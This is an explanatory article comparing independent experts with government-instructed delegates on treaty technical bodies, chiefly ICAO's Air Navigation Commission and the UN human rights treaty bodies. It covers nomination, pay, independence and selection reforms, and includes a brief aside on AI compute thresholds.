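# Independent Experts and Instructed State Representatives on Treaty Technical Bodies

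## What it means to serve in a personal capacity

Many treaties create a technical body, a committee that makes or recommends decisions requiring specialist knowledge, such as which chemicals to ban or what instruments an airliner must carry. Most technical bodies report to a political body (a council, committee or conference of states) that can adopt, change or reject their advice. Governments staff some technical bodies with delegates who follow their government's instructions. They nominate specialists to serve on others in a personal capacity. These specialists use their own judgment and must not represent or take instructions from any government, including the one that nominated them.

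Suppose a transport ministry has posted two officials to Montreal, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has its headquarters. One sits on the ICAO Council, which adopts international aviation standards. The other sits on the Air Navigation Commission, the group of specialists that recommends them. A draft standard would require new cockpit equipment. The national airline objects to the cost, so the ministry calls both officials and asks them to vote against the standard.

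The instructed representative may treat the ministry's call as an order. He can argue against the draft even if he privately thinks it sound, and the ministry can replace him if he votes for it anyway. The commissioner may also take the call, ask for the airline's cost figures, show them to her colleagues and vote against the draft if the figures persuade her. She is not allowed to vote against it just because the ministry wants her to. States nominate commissioners, but according to ICAO the commissioners "do not represent the interest of any particular State or Region". If the ministry wants its own view heard in the Commission, it can send somebody else. Article 53 of ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets a state join the discussion of a question that especially affects it, without a vote. The distinction is hard to verify from outside, because both officials might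 vote no and an onlooker could not tell who had followed instructions and who had exercised their own judgment.

A member of the ICAO Council is an instructed representative, a delegate who speaks and votes for a government and follows its directions. ICAO describes the Council as made up of "diplomatic representatives" of the countries elected to it.

Some of the most explicit wording on service in a personal capacity comes from human rights law. Each of the main UN human rights treaties has a committee of experts, known as a treaty body, that examines how states carry out their obligations. The chairs of these committees endorsed the United Nations' *Addis Ababa guidelines* (2012), under which members "neither seek nor accept instructions from anyone" about their duties. Members answer to their own conscience and to the committee, and nobody may remove them during their term unless the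 treaty provides for it. The chairs could only recommend these rules to their committees, but many committees have since adopted them. A General Assembly draft (United Nations, 2014) also recalled the requirement of service in a personal capacity.

A government-designated expert falls between an independent expert and an instructed state representative. A government chooses this specialist for a technical committee, and often still employs him or her. The standard example is the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, which assesses long-lived toxic chemicals for possible control under the Stockholm Convention. The committee's *POPRC Members* describes 31 government-designated experts in chemical assessment or management. Parties to the convention nominate them, the conference of all the parties confirms them, and each signs a declaration of interest before starting work. The description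 does not cover how an expert should respond to instructions from her government.

### Nomination, appointment, pay and instruction

Who nominates a member, who appoints her, who pays her and who may give her instructions are four separate matters. A state may therefore nominate a member or pay her salary without her being its representative.

Under Article 56 of the Chicago Convention (reproduced on PacLII), states only nominate commissioners, and the Council appoints them from among the nominees. Several states can share a nominee. On ICAO's list for 1 October 2026, eight European countries, including Austria and Switzerland, backed one commissioner, and seven Nordic and Baltic countries backed another. If nomination carried a right to instruct, the first commissioner could receive conflicting instructions from eight governments.

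Appointment can attach to a person or to a state. States elect named individuals to the UN Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for civil and political rights, whereas seats on the ICAO Council belong to countries. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026) reported that Ethiopia won one of four new seats on 20 November 2026. The 133 votes were for the country, not for a named individual. An amendment had enlarged the Council from 36 states to 40 that June, and ICAO announced at the same time that the Air Navigation Commission would grow from 19 members to 21. The Chicago Convention also treats a Council seat as the state's. If the Council elects one of its own delegates as its President, the delegate's seat falls vacant and the state fills it with somebody else. From then on, the President has no vote and may no longer take instructions from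 home.

Pay does not depend on either of these. Under Article 63, each state bears the expenses of its Council delegate and of its nominees on ICAO's commissions, so the ministry in the example may be paying both of the people it telephones. *How Treaty Body members are nominated and elected*, a guide by the non-governmental organisation International Service for Human Rights, explains that members of the human rights committees receive no salary, only a UN allowance for attending meetings. They therefore have to earn a living elsewhere, possibly at a university or in a government.

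Whether a member serves in a personal capacity depends on whether a state has the right to instruct them, and the treaty has surprisingly little on this for the Air Navigation Commission. Article 59 bans instructions to the President of the Council, the Secretary General and "other personnel", and commits states not to try to influence them. Commissioners are probably not "personnel", because under Article 58 the Council sets the salaries of personnel, whereas states pay the commissioners. The articles on the Commission are also in a separate chapter, which has no clause on independence. A commissioner's duty to refuse a ministry's orders therefore seems to rest more on ICAO's understanding of the role than on the words of the convention.

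Governments do not always describe the role as ICAO does. The Australian Government's *Australia at the International Civil Aviation Organization* uses the phrase "we contribute" for both the Council and the Commission, and on another page the government writes that the country "is represented" in both. In a list of delegates to its 37th Assembly, ICAO identified one delegate, apparently an Australian, as both alternate representative on the Council and member of the Commission. That delegate would have had to follow government instructions on the Council but refuse them on the Commission. More recently, ICAO's *List of Delegates* (2025) included an alternate representative of Australia who by October 2026 was the commissioner nominated by Australia, though she may not have held the posts at the same time. These examples suggest that at least one government sees its nominee as part of its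 own presence in Montreal, though they are not evidence that anybody voted on instructions.

The table below compares eight bodies, including some not yet discussed. ICAO's Air Transport Committee handles the economic side of aviation. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture visits places of detention, and its rules of procedure (reproduced in the online database Atlas of Torture) require members to serve in a personal capacity. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism credited projects that cut emissions in developing countries, and its Executive Board decided which projects qualified. The World Heritage Committee decides which sites join the World Heritage List. Its members are states, and the World Heritage Convention (printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt, 1989) requires them to send people qualified in cultural or natural heritage.

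| Body | Who nominates | Who appoints | Who pays | Who may instruct | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Air Navigation Commission | States, alone or jointly | ICAO Council | Nominating state | Nobody, by ICAO's account; no express ban in the treaty | "persons nominated by contracting States" |
| ICAO Council | States stand for election | Assembly elects the state; the state picks the person | The state | The state | "contracting States elected by the Assembly" |
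| ICAO Air Transport Committee | States, through their Council delegates | ICAO Council | The state | The state | "chosen from among the representatives" |
| UN Human Rights Committee | States, up to two of their nationals each | States parties, by secret ballot | No salary; UN meeting allowance | Nobody | "shall serve in their personal capacity" |
| Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | States | States parties, by secret ballot | No salary; UN meeting allowance | Nobody | "shall serve in their personal capacity" |
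| Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee | States | Conference of the Parties confirms | Usually the home employer | Unclear from the membership description | "government-designated experts" |
| Clean Development Mechanism Executive Board | Regional and other groups of states | Meeting of the Kyoto Protocol's parties | Board budget covers attendance for members from developing countries | Nobody | "shall act in their personal capacity" |
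| World Heritage Committee | States stand for election | States parties elect the state; the state picks the person | The state, as a rule | The state | "choose as their representatives persons qualified" |

States make the nominations in every row, so nomination does not distinguish the forms. Pay is little help either, since a state pays both its Council delegate and its commissioner.

### Independence, impartiality and expertise

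A member who is free from instructions may still be biased. Independence means freedom from someone else's control, while impartiality means the absence of bias from any source. A retired chemist who has not heard from her government in years is independent, but she is not impartial if she goes easy on her country's factories out of loyalty or because she knows their difficulties better than those of other countries' factories. Conversely, a delegate may be instructed to follow the evidence, in which case his position is unbiased even though he is not independent.

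The Addis Ababa guidelines cover both qualities. Besides banning instructions, they warn that a country must not receive, or appear to receive, more favourable treatment because one of its nationals was elected to a committee. A measurable difference of this kind is a home-country effect, and researchers have looked for it in several bodies ("Measured favouritism toward home countries and allies"). The usual remedy is recusal, in which a member withdraws from a decision because he or she, or the home country, has a stake in it. The guidelines require a member to stay out of the room while the committee examines a complaint against his or her own state.

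Rules against bias can also apply to instructed representatives. No delegate on the ICAO Council may have a financial interest in an international airline, and no state may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. The first rule covers the delegate's private interests but not his government's, so he may still defend the national airline if the ministry wants him to.

Treaties often require expertise without requiring independence. The World Heritage Convention requires states to choose qualified people, but in the same sentence describes them as "representatives". Similarly, Article 56 of the Chicago Convention requires commissioners to have "suitable qualifications and experience" in aeronautics, but does not specify whose interests they serve. A body can therefore consist entirely of specialists who act on instructions from their states.

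Bodies also differ in how much distance from government they expect of their members. The Addis Ababa guidelines treat a political affiliation with the executive branch as compromising in itself, so a senior ministry official would be a doubtful choice for the Human Rights Committee even if the ministry gave no instructions. ICAO accepts commissioners whose governments pay them. This is practical, because much of the world's expertise in air navigation is in national aviation authorities, and a rule against officials would exclude many of those experts.

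### Agents and trustees

Political scientists distinguish agents from trustees to explain why a government would pay for an expert it cannot instruct. An agent acts for a principal, which sets the terms, monitors the work, and can change the terms or dismiss the agent. A trustee acts for the good of a beneficiary, guided by personal judgment or professional standards. Giandomenico Majone argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) that governments use agents to save time and effort, but use trustees to make their commitments credible. A trustee who obeyed the government could not serve that purpose. Karen Alter applied the distinction to international courts in *Agents or Trustees?* (2008), arguing that states influence trustees mainly through persuasion and appeals to legitimacy, because threats to rewrite their mandate are less effective.

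The Council delegate in Montreal is plainly an agent. The commissioner has a trustee's duties, and ICAO names the beneficiary as "the entire international civil aviation community". But she also has some of an agent's incentives, because her government pays her and will decide whether to nominate her again.

Governments value independent experts mainly for their credibility. If a country exports a pesticide and its instructed delegate calls the pesticide harmless, other delegations will discount the statement, even if it is true. They have more reason to believe an expert who is free to say the opposite. Independent advice can also give states a shared set of facts. Governments that disagree about who should bear the cost of a ban may still accept the same estimate of the chemical's toxicity, which narrows their argument to the political questions. However, each government does best if other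 countries' experts are independent while its own secretly takes instructions. The arrangement therefore depends on mutual restraint, and breaches are hard to detect.

A state gives up some control when it nominates an expert who serves in a personal capacity. She may recommend something expensive or embarrassing to that state. She may also decide how much risk is worth how much money as though it were a technical question, when voters could reasonably expect their government to make that choice. An instructed delegate at least answers to a government that is itself accountable to somebody. The loss of control is largest in a body that works by consensus, where a decision passes when no member formally objects. A government with an instructed delegate there can veto a decision, but it gives up that power if it sends someone it cannot instruct.

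Governments can limit the control they give up by keeping the final decision. The Air Navigation Commission only recommends standards, and the Council adopts them ("The ICAO Air Navigation Commission, from nomination to adopted standard"). A ministry that loses the argument in the Commission can therefore still oppose the standard in the Council. If the Council adopts it, a state that finds it impracticable may notify ICAO under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention that its own practice differs. Governments gave up more in the Clean Development Mechanism, whose Executive Board itself registered projects and issued credits worth money, although the Kyoto Protocol's parties kept authority over the board.

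### Compute thresholds and efficiency gains

Governments would face the same choice if they agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI models. Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Developers can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes as methods improve. The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. If a capability takes C FLOP today and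 the gain is a factor g each year, the same capability will take C/gᵗ after t years. Suppose g is 3. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, far below a threshold fixed at 10²⁵. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall by the same factor of nine. Somebody would have to estimate that factor from incomplete evidence, while companies kept many of their methods secret. A low estimate would leave the threshold higher, which would suit any country whose developers were training models just beneath it.

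## The ICAO Air Navigation Commission, from nomination to adopted standard

Governments have faced this choice in aviation since the 1940s, and they settled on independent advice followed by a political decision. The ICAO Council adopts international standards as annexes to the Chicago Convention, of which there are 19. According to ICAO, the Air Navigation Commission has considered and recommended the standards in 17 of them, on subjects from pilot licences to runway design. The other two cover border formalities and security. States must either follow the standards in an annex or declare that they do not. Annexes also contain recommended practices, which ICAO only encourages states to follow.

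### The route of a standard

Annex 19, the newest, is an example. It requires states to make airlines, air traffic control providers and others run a safety management system, a formal procedure for finding hazards and reducing them before they cause an accident. ICAO already had such rules in several annexes, and in 2010 a conference of senior aviation officials in Montreal recommended bringing them together. Proposals for standards can also come from a single state, an industry body or ICAO's own staff.

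A panel, which is a group of experts from states and international organisations, did the drafting. The Commission gives each panel tasks in a particular field. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a guide by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), names the Safety Management Panel as the originator of Annex 19.

A panel's draft goes to the Commission for preliminary review. The commissioners check whether it is technically sound and ready for governments to see, and they can change it. ICAO then sends the draft to all member states and interested international organisations in a State letter asking for comments. The Commission considers the replies in a final review, makes any further changes and sends its recommendation to the Council. The Commission spends much of its time on these two reviews. IFATCA's *ANC Liaison*, a report by the federation's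 observer on about two and a half sessions, covers several of each, along with panel reports and draft reports to the Council.

The final review can be awkward for a commissioner because she may have to weigh comments from the government that nominated and pays her. If her ministry has objected in writing to the cost of a draft, she knows what it wants even if nobody there contacts her.

The Council then votes on the proposed standard. Article 90 of the Chicago Convention requires the support of two-thirds of the Council at a meeting called for the purpose. That was 24 votes when the Council had 36 members and is now 27 out of 40, so 14 states can block a standard by voting against it or abstaining. Under Article 54, the Council must consider the Commission's recommendations but does not have to accept them. The Council adopted Annex 19 on 25 February 2013.

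Before a newly adopted standard takes effect, the Council submits it to all member states, which have three months, or longer if the Council allows, to register their disapproval. A majority, currently 97 out of 193, can stop it. States that do nothing in effect count as supporters, so this is a weak check on any standard that most governments merely find inconvenient. Annex 19 took effect on 15 July 2013, and states had to apply it from 14 November, a little over three and a half years after the conference in Montreal.

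A state whose objections failed at every stage can still file a difference under Article 38, but it must do so immediately. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days from adoption to give notice or say what it plans to do. The Council then informs every other state. In practice, the Council's adoption resolutions usually set a later deadline, about a month before the standard applies.

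This right to differ fits the Chicago Convention, which the official collection of US laws titles the *Convention between the United States of America and other governments* (1944). Article 1 recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. But using the right can make it harder to fly abroad. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a record of the shortfall, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters. States also cannot opt out of the rules for flying over the high seas, where Article 12 applies the international rules to everyone.

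A government can defend its interests at many other points, so a compliant commissioner is less valuable to a ministry, but still has some value. A small change during a technical review attracts less attention than a fight in the Council. It also alters the rule for every country, whereas a difference affects only the country that files it.

### Nomination, appointment and the distribution of seats

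Before it appoints commissioners, the Council must ask all member states for nominations. Article 56 requires suitable experience "in the science and practice of aeronautics" but no particular degree or number of years, so the Council must judge what is suitable. The convention sets no length of term and no limit on reappointment, but ICAO gives the term as three years. The Council appoints the Commission's president for one year at a time, and the commissioners choose two vice-presidents. In October 2026 the president was Canada's nominee, and the vice-presidents were the nominees of Spain and Côte d'Ivoire.

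The Commission typically holds three nine-week sessions a year, each including a three-week recess, so members spend about 18 weeks in meetings, not counting preparation. A state that wants a seat has to support a specialist in Montreal for this time, and the cost probably deters some poorer countries from nominating anyone.

Only 32 of ICAO's 193 member states backed a commissioner on the October 2026 list, 15 of them through two joint European nominations. European states, including Russia, nominated seven of the 19 commissioners. Asian and Pacific states outside the Middle East nominated five, states in the Americas four, African states two and Saudi Arabia one. Africa does better on the Council, where it has nine of the 40 seats by allAfrica's count. One reason may be that Article 50 of the convention requires geographic balance on the Council, while Article 56 has no equivalent for the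 Commission. Under Article 50, as quoted in an ICAO paper on Council elections, the Assembly must give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, the largest providers of air navigation facilities, and all the major geographic areas.

*International Civil Aviation Organization* (1949), a summary in the journal *International Organization*, reported that the Council had created the Commission that January, with 12 members. Nine states had already "appointed representatives": Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine were among the nominating states in 2026, although the Netherlands and Sweden now share their nominees with other countries and China's government has changed since 1949. The two lists do not prove that these states held seats throughout the intervening 77 years. Still,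 such a complete overlap would be unlikely if the Council chose members purely on individual merit from a worldwide pool.

The states that nominate commissioners also have a large say in appointing them. *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) lists the 40 states on the enlarged Council. Of the 19 commissioners, 17 were nominated by at least one of these states. The exceptions are the nominees of Côte d'Ivoire and Russia. Russia failed to win re-election to the Council in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, but its nominee was on the Commission four years later. The Council seems to keep technical appointments at least partly separate from its members' political disputes.

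### The enlargement from 19 to 21 members

The amendment that raises the Commission's membership to 21 is in force, but ICAO had not filled the two new seats by October 2026. The Assembly approved the amendment on 1 October 2016. Its text, which the UK government (2022) published for Parliament, required 128 ratifications. Going by the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 56*), Ecuador supplied the 128th on 12 June 2026. Three days later, ICAO's *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026) announced the expansion, but the Council had not yet considered the two appointments. ICAO's list for 1 October 2026 still had 19 names.

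The Dutch record does not list Australia, China, Russia or the United States, all of which nominate commissioners. Under Article 94, an amendment comes into force only for the states that have ratified it. But the Commission cannot have 21 members for some states and 19 for others, so in practice these four will have to accept the larger number.

Almost ten years is a long wait for two additional seats, and the previous enlargement, from 15 members to 19, took even longer. The *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* that made that change was signed in October 1989 and entered into force in April 2005, according to ICAO's status list. Adding a duty of independence to Article 56 would require the same procedure.

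### The legal basis of independence

The treaty currently contains no such duty, but its wording offers some support for ICAO's account of commissioners as independent. Article 57 lets the Commission set up technical subcommissions on which any state "may be represented", and Article 54 has the Council choose the Air Transport Committee from among its members' "representatives". The Commission, by contrast, consists of "persons". The drafters apparently had a different kind of member in mind for the Commission, though they did not explain the difference. The 1949 journal summary still called the first members representatives, so the distinction was not obvious to everyone at the time.

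Two sets of rules under the treaty cover the Commission. ICAO's *Rules of Procedure for the Council* (2022) have an appendix on how the Council appoints the Commission's members, alternates and president. The Commission also has rules for its own meetings, and ICAO published a second edition of these, *Rules of procedure for the Air Navigation Commission*, in 1975. A binding duty of independence would have to come from one of these documents or from the terms on which the Council appoints commissioners. The Council's rules include a code of conduct for its President and the Secretary General, but no separate code for commissioners.

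A duty that exists only in rules or practice is less secure than one in a treaty. The Council's rules include a section on how it may amend or suspend them, and it can do so without ratification by parliaments. A Council that no longer wanted independent advice could therefore weaken the Commission's independence much faster than states could protect it by treaty. But the Council could also add a declaration of interests or a rule on recusal within months.

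### The Council, the panels and the environmental committee

The Council, the panels and the environmental committee also help make standards, and they draw on many of the same governments and specialists.

Council representatives take instructions, but they may know as much about ICAO's work as the commissioners do. In a list of representatives for 2022 to 2025, ICAO recorded that Mexico's representative had held the post since May 2007, six times as long as a commissioner's three-year term.

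Panels are more open to organised interests than the Commission is. IFATCA lists 12 panels on which it sits and six on which it does not. In the Commission, it is only one of eight industry observers. The others represent airports, air navigation service providers, airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots, business aviation and private aircraft owners. This arrangement lets interest groups help with drafting but not decide what to recommend. It allows the people who will have to use a procedure to point out early that it won't work. But commissioners who review a panel's draft start from a text that interested parties helped to write, and in a highly specialised field they may struggle to spot what those parties left out.

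The Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection drafts standards for aircraft noise and engine emissions. ICAO's website groups it with the Commission as "Council-appointed expert bodies", but the committee's legal position is weaker. The Chicago Convention requires ICAO to have an Air Navigation Commission, whereas the Council itself created the committee in 1983 and could abolish or redesign it without amending the treaty.

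The environmental committee's work also affects commercial interests more directly. In 2016 it recommended the first carbon dioxide standard for aeroplanes, which the Council adopted the following year. Such a limit can be easy for one manufacturer to meet and expensive for another. Only a few countries build large airliners, and an expert from one of them can often tell which company a proposed limit would favour. Many air navigation standards, such as the format of a weather report, have no comparable effect on national industries. Good conduct in the Commission would therefore be only limited evidence that experts can resist pressure when a limit favours some manufacturers over others.

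### Evidence on independence in practice

The people who might put pressure on commissioners are often their employers. The usual employer is probably a transport ministry or civil aviation authority. ICAO's list gives each commissioner's nominating states but not their employer, so it does not show how many of the 19 also work in national delegations in Montreal.

Individual cases confirm that the two roles overlap. The Australian was both an alternate Council representative and a commissioner. An ICAO delegate list from the early 2010s placed the Commission's president, Christian Schleifer-Heingartner, in Austria's delegation, and he became Austria's representative on the Council in October 2022. ICAO also listed an "Air Navigation Commissioner" among Brazil's delegates to the 38th Assembly in 2013.

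Anita Adjei-Nmashie moved in the opposite direction. She became Ghana's representative on the Council in October 2022, and by October 2026 she was a commissioner. Uganda, not Ghana, had nominated her. Uganda may have given her experience more weight than her earlier service for another government, or African states may have agreed to share the seat.

A commissioner who joins a national delegation for an Assembly may still use her own judgment when the Commission meets. But if she hopes to represent her country on the Council later, or to return to a good job in the ministry, she has an incentive not to embarrass her government. A rule against instructions would not remove this incentive, because it exists even when no one instructs her.

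All of this evidence is indirect, because it concerns pay, careers and seats rather than how any commissioner argued or voted. ICAO's statement that commissioners act independently describes their duty and does not show how they behave. A direct test would compare each commissioner's position on a draft with the written comments of the nominating government and of other governments. The most informative cases would be those in which the nominating government objected to the cost to a national company but the technical evidence supported the draft. Agreement on other drafts would prove little, because a commissioner and her ministry often rely on the same engineers.

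## How governments choose the independent experts

Outsiders can follow the choice of experts more closely in the UN human rights treaty bodies than in the Air Navigation Commission, because candidates for the treaty bodies must win an election. The UN circulates their CVs, and campaigners question some of them in public. Governments still control both nomination and election, and each chooses its nominees alone.

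### From national search to secret ballot

On 15 June 2026, states met in New York to fill nine of the 18 seats on the Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 28 of the covenant calls for members "of high moral character and recognized competence in the field of human rights", but the covenant does not specify how governments should find them.

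Some governments search openly for candidates. The United Kingdom advertises the position in major newspapers, according to *When states elect the experts*, a Maastricht University post by the political scientist Valentina Carraro. Others are less transparent and sometimes nominate people closely connected to the government. Carraro attributes this to vague appointment rules, which leave states a great deal of discretion.

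The UN's timetable also discourages a proper search. For the 2026 election to the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the International Disability Alliance, a network of disability organisations, said in its guidance that it expected the Secretary-General to invite nominations by early December 2025, and the deadline was early February. Child Rights Connect's *Summary Report* (2018), which drew on consultations with states, noted that a selection takes one to two years of planning in many countries. A ministry that starts looking when the invitation arrives will probably choose somebody it already knows. It could start earlier, because terms have fixed lengths and the UN human rights office has drawn up lists of coming vacancies.

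Sixteen countries each nominated one candidate for the June 2026 election, although they could have nominated two. More than 170 states belong to the covenant, so about nine in ten nominated nobody. GQUAL, which campaigns for equal numbers of women and men in international posts, reports in *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* (2026) that six candidates came from Africa and five from Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one from Asia and the Pacific and one from the Western group. Seven candidates were women, and all seven would have had to win for the committee to reach gender parity.

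Governments then campaign for their candidates, often by trading votes. At an event in 2017, Ibrahim Salama, who headed the treaty branch of the UN human rights office, criticised this "horse trading" and the absence of national rules on selection, according to a summary by TB-Net (2017), a group of non-governmental organisations that work with the treaty bodies. The form of the ballot makes trading easy. In June 2026, each government could vote for nine people but had at most one candidate of its own, so it had at least eight votes to trade for support in that election or another. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can check whether a government kept its promise. Governments also do not have to explain why they passed over a better-qualified candidate.

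Vote trading probably harms committees' expertise more than their independence. A government that backs another country's nominee in exchange for a favour gains nothing if the nominee takes orders from his own government, but it may not examine him closely. A loyal official therefore reaches a committee mainly because his own government nominated him and the others did not object, so reforming how governments choose nominees is likely to matter more than reforming how states vote on them.

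A candidate needs an absolute majority of the states voting, and if more candidates reach it than there are seats, those with the most votes are elected. Azerbaijan's nominee, Fuad Zarbiyev, a professor of international law in Geneva, received 131 votes in the first round, more than any other candidate, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, which cited the country's foreign ministry. A nominee evidently does not have to work for the government that nominates him, although the ministry still had reason to publicise Zarbiyev's win as a national success.

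The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has a much smaller electorate. The 54 states on the UN's Economic and Social Council elect its members, so each bargain counts for more. Ethiopia's candidate, Abdi Jibril Ali, won 49 votes in April 2026, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *Ethiopian Human Rights Expert Elected to UN Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Committee* (2026).

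Members of the Human Rights Committee serve four-year terms and may stand for re-election if a state renominates them, so members who want another term have a reason not to annoy their own government ("Rules that are meant to protect experts after appointment").

### Who sits on the committees

In a note for the committees' chairs, the UN (2012) classified all 171 members of the ten treaty bodies by their current position. Of these, 31 were diplomats or government officials (18.1%) and 49 were academics (28.7%). Judges and lawyers made up another 14.6%, consultants and advisers 11.1%, and staff of non-governmental organisations 8.8%. The table gives the figures for each committee.

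| Committee | Members | Serving diplomats or officials | Retired diplomats or officials | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | 17 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 18 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Racial Discrimination | 18 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Discrimination against Women | 23 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Committee against Torture | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | 25 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
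| Rights of the Child | 18 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Migrant Workers | 14 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 18 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Enforced Disappearances | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 171 | 31 | 11 | 49 |

The share of officials varies widely between committees. Officials held eight of the 14 seats on the Committee on Migrant Workers, and their share of all seats falls to under 15% if that committee is excluded. About 45 states had joined its treaty, none of them from the Western group, so it had unusually few countries to draw members from. Academics held more than half the seats on the Human Rights Committee. States used broadly similar procedures to elect both committees, which suggests that a committee's makeup depends heavily on whom states nominate.

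The 18.1% probably understates the share of members with government ties. Adding retired officials and the three members of parliament brings the total to 45 of 171, or 26%. That total still excludes consultants whose clients are governments and academics who have worked for a ministry. One CV that the UN (2025) circulated before an election to the racial discrimination committee lists teaching alongside the reform of Qatar's public schools and of Qatar University, so the candidate could reasonably be classed as an academic or an adviser. But a job title is weak evidence about conduct, because a civil servant may act independently on a committee and a professor may be hoping to become an ambassador.

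All the terms running in 2012 have since ended, so the figures describe the committees of that period, not those of 2026.

### What insiders think of the result

In *Electing the Experts*, Carraro (2019) examined whether such a political process can produce independent committees. She studied the formal rules and the informal dealings around them, using an original survey and 40 semi-structured interviews. She found that the elections were highly political and that negotiations between states often influenced the outcome. Participants saw wide variation in individual members' expertise and independence, but most considered the committees satisfactory overall on both counts. Carraro called the level "surprisingly high" given how states choose the members.

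Her explanation is that a committee can be more independent than some of its members. Members adopt most decisions by consensus, so a member who wants to spare a friendly government has to persuade the others ("How voting rules limit or magnify national bias"). Zyberi and Salama (2023), in *The Influence of Politics on the Work of the UN Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, similarly name expertise, independence and collegiality as the committees' main assets in a political environment. Both write as insiders, since Gentian Zyberi sat on the Human Rights Committee and Salama is the official who had complained of horse trading. *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, an overview by the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, also concludes from the research that the experts keep "at least a certain degree of independence".

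Carraro's study measured perceptions of the committees, not their decisions. A survey can establish that people who deal with a committee trust it, but they may not notice if it asks one country slightly gentler questions than another. Some of them also have an interest in a favourable answer, because members would be judging themselves and governments would be judging bodies they elected. What counts as "satisfactory" also depends on expectations, and people who have watched the vote trading may be satisfied with a committee simply because its members don't take instructions from governments.

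*Experts' active representation in the UN treaty bodies* (2025) found that the longer a member of the Committee against Torture had served, the less critical the committee's reports were of that member's home country ("Measured favouritism toward home countries and allies"). This finding is compatible with *Electing the Experts*, because a committee could be lenient towards a few states and fair to almost all the others, and most people who know it would still call it independent.

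### The Fathalla episode

Carraro's Maastricht University post describes a case in which a member's views caused a public dispute. On 30 October 2018, the Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment No. 36, its interpretation of the right to life. Under this interpretation, states must provide safe and legal access to abortion in certain cases, including when a pregnancy endangers the woman's life or health. During the adoption, Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador whom Carraro identifies as the committee's chair, said that giving people a free hand to end the life of a fetus without a legal reason was "by itself a violation of the right to life". Other members protested, partly because his statement contradicted parts of the document they were adopting.

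Carraro suggests that Fathalla was in a minority and that the need for consensus kept his views out of the text. She infers this from the outcome, but it is plausible. If she is right, the committee's procedure worked as its defenders would hope, and the damage was to its reputation. Another researcher, Nina Reiners, commented that members who cast doubt on their own decisions "risk the credibility of the institution", and that a member's professional background affects how credible the body appears.

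The episode is weak evidence of government control. People oppose abortion without being instructed to, and a professor or judge with no government ties might have made the same statement. His career mattered because onlookers cannot tell whether an ambassador, even a retired one, is giving his own opinion when he takes a position his government would probably like. That doubt, even if unfounded, weakens a committee whose influence depends on persuasion. Carraro's interviewees tended to see academics as more objective than members with closer government ties.

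### Rules that could weaken government control

The simplest reform is to let people apply for themselves. The UN already does this for its special procedures, the individual experts who report to its Human Rights Council on a country or a theme. Twenty-eight people applied in early 2026 to be the independent expert on the rights of older persons, according to GQUAL's *Analysis of Mandate Holders Appointed during the 61st Session of the HRC* (2026). Three reached the shortlist, and the post went to Zvezdan Pirtošek of Slovenia. By comparison, the Human Rights Committee election that June had fewer than two candidates per seat.

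An open call widens the field and lets candidates be considered without their own government's approval, so a critic of that government has some chance. Diplomats still decide who is suitable for special procedures, because five ambassadors draw up the shortlist. The wider field has not made the experts on older persons geographically diverse, as nobody from Africa or from Asia and the Pacific has held the post. The UN also used an open call for its scientific panel on AI ("Staffing a body that reviews compute thresholds").

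The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change goes further. *The Institutional Design of Scientific Advisory Boards on Climate Change*, a comparison of several such boards, reports that its 15 members are senior scientists chosen through an open selection procedure. No more than two may share a nationality, and they serve four-year terms, renewable once. The management board of the European Environment Agency, where member states have seats, appoints them, but no state has its own nominee. The scientists also have some control over their agenda, and one of them initiated a report on the crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Still, the board only advises, and it serves countries that already share a legislature and a court. Governments with less in common may insist on choosing their own experts.

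Under independent screening, states still nominate candidates, but someone else checks them. The treaty bodies have only an unofficial version of this. In May 2026, GQUAL and two Geneva organisations invited all 16 candidates for the Human Rights Committee to answer questions in public, including on their independence, and nine accepted. Ten candidates took part in a similar event for the disability committee, described in GQUAL's *Online public presentation of candidates to the CRPD Committee*. These sessions give voters and the public information that a CV does not contain, but candidates can decline without penalty, and a state that has already promised its vote has little reason to listen.

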